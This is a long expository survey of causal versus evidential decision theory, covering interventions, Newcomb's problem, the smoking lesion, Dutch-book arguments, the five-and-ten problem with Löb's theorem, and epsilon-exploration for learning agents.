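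Woodward's conditions allow an intervention to have causes. A coin toss has causes, but they are unrelated to recovery. Similarly, a decision is not disqualified just because beliefs and desires cause it. The problem arises when the causes of those beliefs and desires also affect the outcome. If a patient takes a drug because she feels terrible, and she feels terrible because her infection is severe, then her decision is correlated with severity and fails the independence condition. Roy's hunters and fishers also fail it, because each decides by comparing the two potential outcomes.

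A decision can also fail to act as a switch, because other causes may still influence the action. A smoker may resolve to quit and then light a cigarette out of habit. The resolution makes smoking less likely, but addiction still influences what the smoker does, so the resolution is at best an instrument.

### Decision theory with interventions

In 1994 the philosophers Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour used interventions to reinterpret the dispute between evidential and causal decision theory. Stern (2016), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Practical Reasoning in Causal Graphs*, explains the idea with the case of Moriah, who wants yellowish skin for a zombie costume. People with yellowish skin are more likely to be fatigued, because iron deficiency can cause both. But Moriah's plan to dye her skin does not come from an iron deficiency, so the fact that she made her skin yellowish is not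 evidence of fatigue, as simply having yellowish skin would be.

This follows from the causal Markov condition, a standard assumption that a variable, given its direct causes, is independent of everything it does not affect. We can draw an intervention as an outside cause whose only arrow points into the action. The action's usual causes also point into it, but separate causes of the same thing are independent unless we have observed their common effect or something that follows from it. The intervention therefore carries no information about Moriah's iron levels or, in Newcomb's problem, about the predisposition behind the prediction. An agent that models its choice as an intervention will take both boxes even if it uses EDT's formula. Meek and Glymour concluded that the two camps can share a rule for choosing, and that they disagree about whether an agent intervenes when it decides.

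Pearl considers it common sense that it does, so he uses the CDT formula, E[U | do(A = a)]. The philosopher Christopher Hitchcock made a more modest proposal in 2016, which is to use causal models to make explicit what we are assuming about a decision and what question we are asking. Stern's own rule allows for an agent that does not know the causal structure of its situation:

U(a) = Σ_K C(K) · V(do(A = a), K)

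Each K is a causal hypothesis, made up of a graph and the chances that go with it. C(K) is the agent's confidence in K, and the last term is the value of intervening to do a if K is true.

### An agent that doubts it is intervening

Stern argues that an agent facing Newcomb's problem may have good reason to think it is *not* intervening. If the predictor would be right in every possible case, nothing can influence the choice except what also determines the prediction, because any other influence would sometimes make the choice differ from the prediction. The choice therefore can't be an intervention. The same is true if the predictor is right 95% of the time and her errors are pure chance, which nobody can influence. One-boxing is then worth $950,000 and two-boxing $51,000, and Stern thinks the agent should take one box.

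An agent may also be unsure whether it is intervening. It could average the interventional and conditional values, weighting the first by its confidence c that it is intervening and the second by 1 − c. With the 95% predictor, two-boxing gains $1,000 if the agent is intervening and loses $899,000 if it is not. The agent should therefore take both boxes only if c is above 899/900, or about 99.9%.

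Stern rejects this average because there is more than one way of failing to intervene. Suppose Moriah also knows that children who are obsessed with Halloween tend to have yellowish skin and to be unpopular at school. Her plan might come from such an obsession, in which case it is a bad sign for her popularity. She is still sure that it does not come from an iron deficiency. But the average uses everything that correlates with yellowish skin, so it would make her worry about fatigue too. Stern's solution is to condition on the *intention* to act, and to let each causal hypothesis specify where the intention comes from:

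U(x) = Σ_K P(K) · V(I = iₓ, K)

where iₓ is the intention to do x. This rule has a consequence that most philosophers reject. In the smoking problem, an agent who suspected that the common cause of smoking and cancer was behind its intention to smoke would have a reason not to. Stern accepts this, since on that hypothesis the intention really does make cancer more likely.

One objection is that an agent whose choice has such causes is not really deciding, so an agent can ignore the possibility that its choice has them. Stern replies with an argument from the philosopher Michael Dummett. If I do not know what I will do, and I will do whatever I decide, then I can rule out some possibilities by deciding. Stern adds that an agent that is fairly sure, but not certain, that it is intervening plainly has something to deliberate about.

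In the later paper *The Chances of Choices*, Stern gives the two-boxer a better version of the objection. The two-boxer can admit that she is probably not intervening, but hold that the norms of rational choice apply only if she is, so she should consider only that case when choosing. This position is consistent, but against the 95% predictor, an agent that adopted it while almost sure it was not intervening would give up nearly $900,000 in expectation.

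### Interventions that still carry information

Even an agent that is certain it is intervening can learn from its choice about something it did not cause. In an example with numbers that Stern takes from earlier work on probability, the agent considers two hypotheses equally likely.

| Hypothesis | Chance of choosing the action | Chance of an illness that the action does not affect |
|---|---|---|
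| A | 20% | 40% |
| B | 80% | 60% |

Action and illness are independent under each hypothesis. But choosing the action is evidence for B, so it raises the probability of the illness from 50% to 56%. Stern's formula with C(K) avoids this problem by keeping the agent's confidence in A and B fixed while the agent compares actions. Stern argues that Pearl's formula does not avoid the problem when an agent applies the formula to its overall beliefs.

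The correlation would disappear if both hypotheses gave the action the same chance. In *The Chances of Choices*, Stern considers two assumptions that would guarantee this, namely that an agent making a genuine choice knows its chance of choosing each option, and that all these chances are equal. He leaves open whether we should accept either. In a trial, an experimenter can satisfy both by assigning treatments with a fair coin, because everyone then knows that each treatment has a 50% chance, but a deliberating agent has to assume that both hold for its own choice.

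Another difficulty arises when an agent already knows something about the results of its action. In *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice*, Stern describes a burglar who will pick one of 1,000 houses at random and break down its door. A crystal ball shows you that your door will be down tomorrow. If you kick it down yourself, your chance of being burgled is only 1 in 1,000. If you don't, the burglar is the likely reason it will be down. Kicking down the door therefore seems to protect you, although it has no influence on the burglar. The analyst in the Minneapolis example made a similar mistake by selecting cases based on something the lottery had influenced.

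Stern's repair is for the agent to reason as if an outside intervention, unrelated to the agent or the burglar, will bring the door down. The agent then has no reason to kick it, which is CDT's answer. But the crystal ball showed only that the door would be down, so the agent is updating on more than it has learned. Stern acknowledges that this could be the start of an argument against CDT.

A more basic problem with Woodward's conditions is that an agent needs causal knowledge to check them. In *"Click!" Bait for Causalists*, Price and Liu (2018) argue that the causal facts in Newcomb problems are themselves open to dispute. They discuss Dummett's example of a man who finds that envelopes never contain bills if he says "Click!" before opening them. If A causes B when it makes sense to do A in order to get B, then we must decide whether saying "Click!" to avoid bills makes sense before we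 can say whether it prevents them. If we insist instead that causes never come after their effects, we need to explain why rational action should respect that rule.

### Marking where the data came from

The statistician Philip Dawid relies less on arrows. Dawid (2020), in *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, adds an indicator F to the model, which shows how the treatment X came about. F = 1 means that someone decided to give the treatment, F = 0 that someone decided to withhold it, and F = ∅ that the treatment arose in some uncontrolled way, as in most observational data. Causal assumptions then become claims about what stays the same across these regimes. The simplest one is

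Y ⊥ F | X

where ⊥ means "is independent of". It means that the outcome depends on which treatment a patient had, and not on whether a decision-maker imposed it. The infection example violates this assumption, because 58% of people who chose the drug recovered, but 70% would recover if everyone had to take it. Two weaker assumptions do hold there. Severity is independent of F, and recovery is independent of F given both treatment and severity. These are enough to justify calculating the 70% from observational data.

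For an instrument Z and hidden confounders U, Dawid's assumptions are:

- (Z, U) ⊥ F: imposing the treatment does not change the instrument or the confounders.
- U ⊥ Z | F: the instrument is unrelated to the confounders.
- Y ⊥ Z | (X, U, F): the instrument does not affect the outcome except through the treatment.
- Y ⊥ F | (X, U): the outcome responds to treatment and confounders in the same way in every regime.

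The middle two assumptions are the familiar independence and exclusion. The others connect the observational data to a decision, and Dawid points out that without them the data support no causal conclusion. The last assumption serves the same purpose as consistency. Z need not cause X, since the two may share a cause.

Dawid does not give F a probability, because the decision-maker is free to choose it. The model has a separate distribution Pₐ for each action a, so an agent never has to divide by the probability of an action it is sure not to take. He calls these distributions hypothetical, not counterfactual, because they don't contradict anything that has already happened. But he assumes that the agent is free to act, so he does not explain how an embedded agent would obtain a distribution for each action.

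His notation also helps locate the disagreement about Newcomb's problem. Suppose records show that 99% of past one-boxers found the million. If the contents of the box are independent of F given the choice, that 99% applies to my decision too, and I should take one box. If the contents are independent of F without conditioning on the choice, the overall share of full boxes applies whatever I decide, and I should take both. I cannot learn from records of past players which of these figures will stay the same when I decide.

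### Choosing the genre of a book

Johnston, Ong and Williamson (2025), in *Decision making, symmetry and structure*, ask how a decision-maker could justify treating an action as an intervention. Their example is an author choosing between romance and science fiction. She has a causal model, obtained from a large dataset, in which a book's first-year sales depend on its genre and on the average sales of the author's previous books. According to the model, do(genre = romance) leads to higher sales for someone with her record. But she cannot set the genre directly; she can only try to write a romance, which a bookseller will later classify. She might be a good science-fiction writer who is bad at romance. She could also write an obvious science-fiction novel designed to trick the bookseller's algorithm into labelling it romance, a case she could not reasonably expect the model to cover.

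Do(genre = romance) is an ambiguous intervention because there are many ways to carry it out, perhaps with different results. The standard example is body mass index (BMI), which a person can lower by dieting, having stomach surgery or losing a limb. This ambiguity is a problem for the consistency assumption. Some writers on causation conclude that a model must specify exactly which variables an action affects. Johnston and colleagues find this requirement too strict. A new diet also changes which supermarket aisles people walk down, but we can conclude that losing weight is good for the heart without studying the effects of the aisles.

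They start instead from a decision model, which gives a probability distribution P_α over outcomes for each option α, with no other causal assumptions and no probabilities for the options themselves. Something must then connect the author's next book to the books in the data. The simplest link is the assumption of *conditionally independent and identical responses*. Write S for sales, G for genre and R for the author's record. The assumption is that there is some unknown response function H such that

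P_α(Sᵢ | Gᵢ, Rᵢ, H) = P_β(Sⱼ | Gⱼ, Rⱼ, H)

for any books i and j, including the one she has yet to write, and any options α and β. Given H, a book's sales must also be independent of the data on other books once we know its own genre and its author's record. If all this is true, she can treat her decision as an (imperfect) intervention on genre. She only needs to know that deciding to write a romance makes the book more likely to be one.

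The assumption is reasonable for a light switch, but what about books? Johnston and colleagues answer with a version of a theorem by the statistician Bruno de Finetti. He showed that treating observations as independent draws from one unknown distribution is equivalent to treating their order as irrelevant. Johnston and colleagues prove that identical responses are similarly equivalent to a symmetry between input–output pairs, provided that every input value keeps recurring. The symmetry has two parts, both of which need only hold after conditioning on some further variable:

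- Swapping pairs makes no difference to the model.
- One pair's input does not affect another pair's output. Inflation breaks this rule, since giving one person $100 makes her $100 richer but giving everyone $100 raises prices.

The symmetry has an implausible consequence. Suppose the author has written 1,000 books and wants to predict the sales of one of them from the other 999 and unlimited data about other people's books. If responses are identical, her other 999 books add nothing to the prediction. In reality, they would probably be a better guide than books by strangers. Assuming identical responses means assuming that observational data are as good as an experiment.

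### When others have done it before

Johnston and colleagues replace this with a weaker assumption that they call *precedent*: whatever the agent can do, in whatever circumstances it might do it, has happened before in the data. Let E stand for the hidden circumstances and methods behind X. The outcome responds to E and X together in the same way everywhere, and any combination of E and X that could follow from the agent's action has a positive probability in the data. This resembles positivity, extended to circumstances that nobody recorded. Precedent is not sufficient by itself, because the mix of circumstances may change when the agent acts:

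P_α(Y | X = x) = Σₑ P(Y | X = x, E = e) · P_α(E = e | X = x)

The data may nevertheless show that E does not matter. Johnston and colleagues imagine a study of people who went to dieticians, sports coaches, surgeons and so on. Suppose that, among people who reach a certain BMI, 10% of dieters and 20% of surgery patients die within ten years. If 80% of the dieticians' clients at that BMI dieted and the rest had surgery, 12% of them die. If only 30% of the surgeons' clients at that BMI dieted and the rest had surgery, 17% die. The gap shows that the method matters. If every group had the same death rate at each BMI, that would suggest that only BMI matters.

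The groups could also match by coincidence. Surgery might be more dangerous, while surgeons' clients are already healthier by exactly enough to hide the difference. The assumption of *absolute continuity of conditionals* rules this out. Roughly, even after learning that the groups match, the decision-maker must give zero probability to an exact balance between hidden factors. The main theorem is that if precedent and absolute continuity hold and Y ⊥ Z | X, where Z is the group, then X and Y have identical responses in the data and after the agent's action. The proof shows that if the groups match, the hidden probabilities must satisfy an equation. If E still makes a difference to Y once X is known, the solutions to that equation have zero volume, so the decision-maker can ignore them.

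The earlier drug example would fail this test, as it should, because the treatment was confounded. Among people who took the drug, 67.9% recovered in the group with an offer and 50% in the group without one. Recovery therefore still depended on the offer given the treatment, even though the offer was a valid instrument.

Johnston and colleagues defend absolute continuity by appealing to the principle of independent causal mechanisms, which holds that the processes producing different variables are not finely tuned to one another. Their theorem also requires that both Z and E influence X. These requirements limit the theorem's use. Real data can only show that an independence holds approximately, and a suitable E may not exist. Suppose sales are independent of an author's identity given the genre. A hidden factor, such as the author's care, might still affect sales but not genre. If our author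 rushes her romance to catch a trend, her sales could be worse than the data suggest, even though the independence was real. Johnston and colleagues suggest looking for datasets with the right pattern of independence and checking whether experiments give the same results.

In Newcomb's problem, a player could learn from the records themselves not to rely on the theorem. Suppose the predictor reads everyone's predisposition perfectly, but people act against it 1% of the time. The share of two-boxers who find the million is 1% in a group where half are predisposed to one-box, and about 8% in a group where 90% are. Even among people who make the same choice, then, the contents of the box depend on the group, so the theorem doesn't justify applying past one-boxers' 99% success rate to the next player's decision. Her expectation should depend on whether her decision comes from the predisposition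 that the predictor read.

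## When does conditioning on one's own action give the same answer as intervening on it?

A patient who knows that her infection is severe can work out what the drug would do for her without a trial, because among severe cases, conditioning on taking the drug gives the same recovery rates as intervening. Conditioning misleads only a patient who doesn't know how severe her infection is.

The same holds for any action A. Let W stand for all of the action's direct causes. An agent that already knows W = w learns nothing more about them by acting, so for any outcome Y

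P(Y | A = a, W = w) = P(Y | do(A = a), W = w)

If an agent could condition on everything that influences its choice, no confounding would remain and it would not need to randomize its action. Much of the dispute between EDT and CDT is about how close an agent can get to conditioning on all of these influences.

### The smoking lesion

Suppose, contrary to fact, that smoking is harmless, and that a lesion makes people more likely both to smoke and to get cancer. Smokers then get cancer more often than non-smokers, so an agent that conditions on smoking gives up a harmless pleasure. CDT cuts the arrow from lesion to smoking, so an agent using CDT smokes.

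In the early 1980s the philosopher Ellery Eells defended EDT with an argument that became known as the tickle defence. He argued that the lesion can only make someone smoke by making her want to, perhaps by giving her a craving, and that she can notice a craving. Suppose that 500 people in 1,000 have the lesion, and that 400 of them feel a craving, compared with 100 of the other 500. Of the people with a craving, 90% smoke, and of those without one, 10% do, whether or not they have the lesion. The lesion gives cancer to 20% of those who have it, and nobody else gets cancer.

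| | Smokers | Of these, cancer | Non-smokers | Of these, cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Craving | 450 | 72 (16%) | 50 | 8 (16%) |
| No craving | 50 | 2 (4%) | 450 | 18 (4%) |
| All | 500 | 74 (14.8%) | 500 | 26 (5.2%) |

Someone who feels the craving has a 16% risk whether or not she smokes. Once she has noticed the craving, smoking gives her no further evidence about the lesion, so EDT also permits her to smoke. Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, interprets the defence as ordinary adjustment for a confounder. The craving lies on the path from lesion to smoking, so conditioning on it blocks that path just as conditioning on the lesion would.

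Not every hidden cause produces a feeling, so Eells instead used a complete description T of the agent's beliefs and desires. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (Khan, 2023) sets out the argument. If a common cause C influences the act A only through T, then P(A | T, C) = P(A | T, not C). Independence is symmetric, so for an agent that knows T, the act is no evidence about C or about anything else that C causes. The argument assumes that the agent can know T and that C does not also change how the agent gets from its beliefs and desires to a choice.

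If both assumptions hold in Newcomb's problem, an agent that follows EDT takes both boxes. The predictor based her prediction on the agent's beliefs and desires, and the agent already knows those, so its choice gives it no further evidence about what is in the closed box. This gives anyone who liked EDT because it wins the million a reason to be wary of the tickle defence.

Later philosophers tried to explain how an agent comes to know T. Brian Skyrms modelled deliberation as a process in which the agent gradually becomes more likely to choose whichever act currently looks better, updating its expectations along the way. In his model, an evidentialist who starts out undecided in Newcomb's problem ends up likely but not certain to one-box. Simon Huttegger added the assumption that deliberation steadily weakens the correlation between act and prediction, and his evidentialist takes both boxes.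 He accepts that this can fail if the agent thinks the predictor knows more about the agent's decision-making than the agent does.

Khan shows that Huttegger's model does not always reconcile the two theories. Death has an appointment with Tereza in whichever city he predicts she will be in. She can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. Survival is worth 10, and fleeing subtracts 1. A causal decision theorist who deliberates wavers, then settles on fleeing with a probability slightly below one half. Suppose Tereza starts out 99% sure Death will be wherever she goes. She then has one probability that Death is in Damascus given that she stays, and another given that she flees, and deliberation moves the two equally until they meet at 50%. Staying is then worth 5 and fleeing 4, so she stays for certain. She now gives Death only an even chance of being in Damascus, although she is sure she will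 be there and began by trusting his predictions. It is hard to see what she could have learned about herself to justify this.

### Conditioning on every input

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has given a version of the argument that does not mention cravings. He imagines an agent with a causal graph so large that it contains all the computation behind the agent's own decision. EDT and CDT agree, he argues, if two conditions hold:

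- The agent's beliefs fit the graph, meaning that they contain all the statistical independences that the graph implies.
- The agent evaluates "I take action X after receiving inputs Z", where Z is everything that feeds into the decision, and not just "I take action X".

An agent in this position can ignore everything upstream of its action. This helps because that part of the graph includes the agent's own thinking, which it could never model in full. On Christiano's account, the agent can use CDT's procedure as a shortcut without believing that causation is anything more than a pattern of independences.

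The first condition fails if the graph shows only physical causes and the world contains a copy of the agent. The agent's output and the copy's output are correlated even after conditioning on all their physical causes that the agent knows about. An EDT agent will act on this correlation, while a CDT agent will ignore it.

Christiano later conceded a problem with the second condition. An agent may lack access to some of its inputs, and then deleting the arrows into its action is not the same as conditioning on those inputs. Suppose a smoker in the example can't tell whether she has the craving. If she deletes the arrow from craving to smoking, her risk of cancer is 10% whether or not she smokes. If she conditions on what she actually knows, it is 14.8% if she smokes and 5.2% if she doesn't. Deleting the arrow treats her as if she had observed the craving and adjusted for it, which she can't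 do. Christiano now considers the original argument badly incomplete as an account of the philosophical dispute, though he still thinks it explains how EDT handles ordinary cases.

Knowing every input causes a different problem. If the agent is deterministic, its inputs fix its action, so every other action has probability zero given those inputs. In the table, this would mean that everyone with a craving smokes, so there would be no data on people who feel the craving and abstain. Statisticians face the same problem when they adjust for confounders, and call it a failure of positivity. The agent needs to know enough about its inputs to remove the confounding, but not enough to deduce its action.

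### Knowing the odds but not the action

Randomness can supply that remaining uncertainty. Abram Demski, one of the two authors of *Embedded Agency*, considers an agent that picks a mixed strategy D, which is a list of probabilities for its actions, and then draws its action A at random from the list. He makes four assumptions:

- Exploration: every action has at least some small probability ε.
- Maximization: only the actions with the highest expected utility get more than ε.
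- Ratifiability: the agent evaluates its actions knowing which strategy it will choose, and the strategy still looks right.
- Implementability: D is the only direct cause of A.

D is the action's only direct cause and the agent knows D, so the equation at the start of this section applies with D in place of W. EDT and CDT therefore assign each action the same expected utility, and the same strategies pass both tests. Exploration keeps the conditional probabilities from becoming 0/0.

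This agent needs much less self-knowledge than Eells's, because it only has to know how likely its cravings make it to act, not what they are. Demski also shows that approximate knowledge is nearly enough. If every strategy the agent thinks it might have gives an action almost the same probability, then taking the action is barely any evidence for one strategy over another.

Under these assumptions, an agent following either theory two-boxes against an imperfect predictor. A one-boxer can object that the predictor reads D, and that D is what the agent really chooses. If the agent compared strategies using EDT, it would pick one that nearly always takes a single box. Demski replies that an agent that knows its strategy cannot sensibly condition on having a different one. This is correct, but it means that the two theories agree only because he evaluates the action rather than the strategy.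 He does not claim that their shared answer is good. He thinks that problems like Newcomb's call for something other than counterfactuals, such as choosing a policy in advance.

### Can an agent trust its own coin?

Implementability is the weakest of the four assumptions. It plays the same role as random assignment in a trial with full compliance. Random assignment can fail if a doctor peeks at the next assignment and holds back a very sick patient, because the patient's health then influences who gets treated.

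One such extra cause is the cosmic ray that makes an agent take the $100 instead of the $1 and then costs it $1,000 for a check-up. How much harm the ray does depends on ε. Suppose a ray strikes once in a million decisions and the agent's strategy takes the $100 once in a hundred. Then rays cause about one in 10,000 of the agent's choices of the $100, and the expected cost of the check-up is about ten cents. If the strategy took the $100 only once in a million decisions, rays would cause about half of those choices, the expected cost would be about $500, and the agent would wrongly prefer the $1. A coin therefore has to select an action much more often than anything else that causes the action and also affects the outcome.

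Experimenters have safeguards that an agent may lack. They can keep the sequence of assignments secret, let outsiders inspect the method, and check that the groups look alike. An agent's random numbers come from the same machine as the rest of its thinking, and a predictor might foresee them. Demski himself says that implementability requires an absurd amount of trust in the agent's randomization, and that many agents never choose a mixed strategy.

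He therefore replaces D with the agent's own estimate of what it will do. Suppose Alice is playing rock-paper-scissors against Bob, who predicts her fairly well. If she notices that she is about to play rock, she expects Bob to play paper and switches to scissors, then expects him to predict that too, and so on until time runs out. She stays uncertain about her move without tossing a coin. The argument still works if her estimate is accurate and depends smoothly on its hidden causes, but it can fail if a tiny change in those causes would make her estimate jump.

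Demski also defends implementability by asking where an agent's causal graph comes from. If an agent learns the graph by experiment and something else influences its coin, it will see action and outcome vary together and wrongly conclude that the action causes the outcome. CDT will then make the same mistake as EDT. This supports the claim that the two theories agree, but gives no reason to think their answer is right. Demski does not consider the defence strong.

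### Bets against an agent with two sets of values

Demski has also argued that an agent whose interventional and conditional expectations differ can be made to lose money for certain (a Dutch book). Suppose an agent expects $10 from intervening to take action *a*, but only $4 conditional on taking it, and thinks it has a 10% chance of taking *a*.

1. Before the decision, a bookmaker offers it a ticket for $0.40. If the agent takes *a*, the ticket pays $10 minus whatever *a* yields. Otherwise it pays nothing. The agent values the ticket at 10% × ($10 − $4) = $0.60 and buys it.
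2. At the moment of choice, the bookmaker offers to buy the ticket back for $0.20. The agent now evaluates *a* as an intervention, so the ticket is worth $10 − $10 = $0 if it takes *a*, and nothing if it does anything else. It sells.

The agent loses $0.20 whatever it does, even though it learned nothing between the two offers and the bookmaker used only numbers the agent also had. Demski concludes that the two expectations should match, not that EDT is the better theory.

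The trick does not work on an action that the agent is sure it will not take, because the ticket is then worthless from the start. Someone who is certain to two-box in Newcomb's problem is therefore safe, since CDT and EDT agree about what two-boxing yields. XOR Blackmail shows how much disagreement this permits. An honest predictor sends a letter demanding money only if exactly one of these is true: the recipient's house has termites, or the recipient will pay. An EDT agent pays because paying is evidence that there are no termites, while a CDT agent refuses because paying does not remove termites. Each agent correctly predicts the result of the action it takes, so no bet on that action will expose a mistake.

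Critics have also questioned the argument for agents that take *a* only when a coin selects it. When such an agent chooses deliberately, it is choosing what to do if the coin does *not* select *a*, so it is sensible to sell a ticket that would be worthless in that case. If the coin does select *a*, the agent may still hold the ticket, so the loss is not certain. Demski answers that CDT is a theory of what any agent should do, and that under CDT this agent should still sell. The critics can respond that the agent's real action is its decision and the coin is part of the environment, so the agent was never evaluating the action that the ticket was about.

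*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a simpler case called Adversarial Offer. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. The day before, she put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not take, and her predictions are 75% accurate. Whichever box he buys has a 25% chance of containing $3, so he loses $0.25 on average. But under CDT, he uses the probabilities he held before choosing. He knows she predicted he would take at most one box, so at least one box must contain $3. His probabilities that each box is full therefore add up to at least 100%, which means at least one of them is 50% or more. Buying that box seems to be worth at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50.

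To turn this into a sure loss, the seller makes her prediction and then, a day before the sale, offers to let the buyer cancel the sale for $0.20. He expects to buy a box if the sale goes ahead and to lose $0.25 on average, so he pays. He could have kept his money by refusing both offers.

If the buyer could choose a box by tossing a coin that the seller cannot predict, he would find $3 at least half the time. But as Oesterheld and Conitzer point out, standard CDT never gives him a positive reason to use the coin, and the seller could empty both boxes if she saw him reach for it. They also discuss two modifications of CDT. In the first, the buyer follows the plan he would have wanted to commit to in advance. He then avoids the $0.20 fee, but he still buys a box in the version with a single decision. In the second, he has no exact probabilities and judges each box by the least favorable probability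 he considers reasonable. He then buys neither box, and he can still two-box in Newcomb's problem.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz denies that CDT ever recommends buying a box. He argues in *More troublesome sequential choices* that a choice must look best by the agent's beliefs at the time of choosing. As soon as the buyer settles on one box, he should expect it to be empty and prefer the other, so he should remain undecided. If the seller cannot foresee how his indecision will end, it randomizes his choice as a coin would, so the buyer makes a profit on average and has no reason to pay the $0.20. If she can foresee it, no option is stable. Schwarz thinks buying nothing is intuitively better then, but he also sees a case for saying that rationality does not determine what the buyer should do.

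In *A dutch book against CDT?*, Schwarz takes a similar approach to a Dutch book by the philosopher Arif Ahmed. Pressing a button costs the agent $1 if a reliable predictor foresaw it and earns the agent $1 if she did not. The agent can then bet on her accuracy, winning $0.50 if she was right and losing $1.50 if she was wrong. Anyone who presses and bets loses $0.50 whatever she predicted. Schwarz finds that not pressing is also stable, since an agent confident that it won't press expects to win $0.50. CDT avoids the loss if it requires the best of the stable choices, but might not if it permits any stable choice.

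It also doesn't follow that EDT makes people richer. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, describes a game in which a player sees a coin toss and announces "Up" or "Down", and a demon who has predicted the player's strategy guesses how the coin landed. EDT says Up for heads and Down for tails, which reveals the result to the demon, and earns 42 on average. One version of CDT always says Up and earns 127. Most of the difference comes from a prize of 400 for fooling the demon after heads, yet the theories disagree only about what to do after tails. If the prize were below 60, EDT would earn more. This undermines arguments from average winnings, but Oesterheld and Conitzer object more narrowly that their buyer hands over money when he could walk away at no cost.

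### When the best act is to leave things alone

Vassend argues that EDT also has trouble in cases without a predictor. In one example, your computer works most of the time, you don't know how to repair it, and there is no repair shop nearby. Leaving it alone is the better choice, because that won't change how it behaves and tinkering will probably make it worse.

For example, a small machine has a hidden part U, which is in state 1 or 2 with equal probability, and a visible part X, which matches U 90% of the time. The machine works when the two match, so it works 90% of the time if you leave it alone. If you force X into either state, you break its link with U, and the machine works only 50% of the time. In CDT, leaving the machine alone means not changing the graph, so the probability that it works stays at 90%.

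For an agent that follows EDT, the overall probability that the machine works is an average over what the agent might do. If the agent gives both kinds of tinkering a 10% chance each, that average is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82%, so leaving the machine alone raises the probability from 82% to 90%. EDT still recommends the right act. But under EDT, the claims that leaving the machine alone makes no difference and that tinkering makes things worse cannot both be true, because any chance of tinkering brings the average below 90%. Conditioning on confounders does not help, since nothing confounds the decision to tinker. Vassend thinks this matters because people often lack exact probabilities and reach the right decision from those two claims alone.

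Vassend's proof requires the agent to give tinkering a probability above zero. An agent that is certain it will leave the machine alone can accept both claims, provided it has conditional probabilities for acts it will never perform, which Vassend allows. An agent that explores cannot do this, because it gives tinkering a positive probability.

An evidentialist could instead add the agent's act to the graph, with "leave alone" as a setting that lets U continue to influence X. Conditioning on the three settings then gives 90%, 50% and 50%. Vassend accepts these numbers but objects that they combine two probability distributions, one for the undisturbed machine and one for the machine together with the agent, and that we need causal reasoning to know how to connect them. If EDT could use any conditional probabilities at all, it could give the same answer as CDT in every case, including the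 smoking lesion.

Dawid's regime indicator makes the connection explicit. The machine's past record comes from the regime in which nobody intervened, so using it to predict what will happen if the agent leaves the machine alone assumes that this regime will continue. An agent that learns from its own history must therefore keep separate records for when it did nothing and when it tinkered. If it pools them, it will expect an untouched machine to work 82% of the time when the true figure is 90%.

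## Can an agent learn its alternatives by sometimes acting at random?

An agent that learns from its own history has no record of actions it never took. If a false belief about an action keeps the agent from taking it, nothing will ever correct that belief. The standard illustration is the five-and-ten problem, in which an agent chooses between a $5 bill and a $10 bill and cares only about money. In the informal version on the forum page *5 and 10*, the agent supposes that it will take the $5. It knows that it always takes the larger amount, so it infers that $5 is more than $10 and takes the $5.

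### An agent that proves the $10 is worthless

Demski and Garrabrant make this precise with two short programs that can refer to each other's code. The universe program U pays out whatever the agent takes. The agent program A searches for proofs of statements of the form "if A takes the $5, U pays x, and if A takes the $10, U pays y", where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof with x greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. If the search runs long enough, the agent always takes the $5, even though this procedure looks safe.

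The reason is Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It states that if a proof system can prove □P → P, where □P means "P is provable", then it can prove P. This is surprising because □P → P only means that the system's proofs of P can be trusted, and one might expect the system to prove that for every P. Now let P be "if A takes the $5, U pays 5, and if A takes the $10, U pays 0".

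1. Suppose P has a proof. The agent finds it, sees that 5 is greater than 0, and takes the $5.
2. The universe then pays 5, so the first half of P is true. The second half is true as well, because A does not take the $10, and in logic an "if" statement with a false first part counts as true.
3. So if P has a proof, P is true. The agent knows both programs and can go through steps 1 and 2 itself, which means it can prove □P → P.
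4. By Löb's theorem, the agent can prove P. It finds the proof and takes the $5.

More thinking would not help, because the agent's own choice makes P true. Demski and Garrabrant also consider an agent that accepts any proof about what both bills pay, starting with the shortest, and takes the better bill. In this simple universe it takes the $10. But if U is harder to analyse, the genuine proof gets longer while the spurious one barely gets longer.

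According to a comment on *Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic*, the failure is unsurprising because the proof uses logic's "if" in place of the counterfactual "if". That is a fair diagnosis of the proof, but a similar failure occurs in agents that use probabilities. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, including statements about what programs will output, and improves them over time. It works like a market in which simple programs trade bets. Scott Garrabrant later showed that one very rich trader could hold the expected value of the $10 near zero, using bets that are void unless the agent takes the $10. The agent never takes it, so the trader loses nothing and can do the same in the next round.

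Even if no real machine is certain of what it will do, an agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still go wrong within that 95%. The cosmic ray discussed earlier shows another difficulty, because it gave the better action a positive probability only in cases where the agent's circuits had failed. Demski and Garrabrant point out that people also make strange predictions about things they would never do. If you imagine taking the $5, you might conclude that you would have to be blind. This does no harm, because you still expect the $5 to be worse.

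### Correcting the belief by trying the other bill

The usual remedy is epsilon-exploration, in which the agent takes each action with at least a small probability ε. Suppose an agent chooses between a $5 bill and a $10 bill every day. On 10% of days, selected at random, it tosses a fair coin to pick a bill, and on other days it takes the bill with the higher expected payoff. It knows that the $5 bill pays $5. It starts out believing that the $10 bill pays nothing, as firmly as if it had tried that bill four times and received nothing. After n real tries, it estimates that the $10 bill pays 10n/(n + 4) dollars.

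| Real tries of the $10 bill | Average day of that try | Estimated payoff | Usual choice afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | $0 | $5 |
| 1 | 20 | $2.00 | $5 |
| 2 | 40 | $3.33 | $5 |
| 3 | 60 | $4.29 | $5 |
| 4 | 80 | $5.00 | either |
| 5 | 100 | $5.56 | $10 |

If the agent sticks with the $5 when the two are tied, it switches to the $10 after about 100 days. It earns an average of $5.25 a day before the switch and $9.75 a day afterwards. Continuing to explore after the switch loses it 25 cents a day, but without exploration it would have earned $5 a day forever. Exploration also defeats Garrabrant's rich trader, because the trader's bets on the $10 now sometimes count, and the trader loses money whenever they do.

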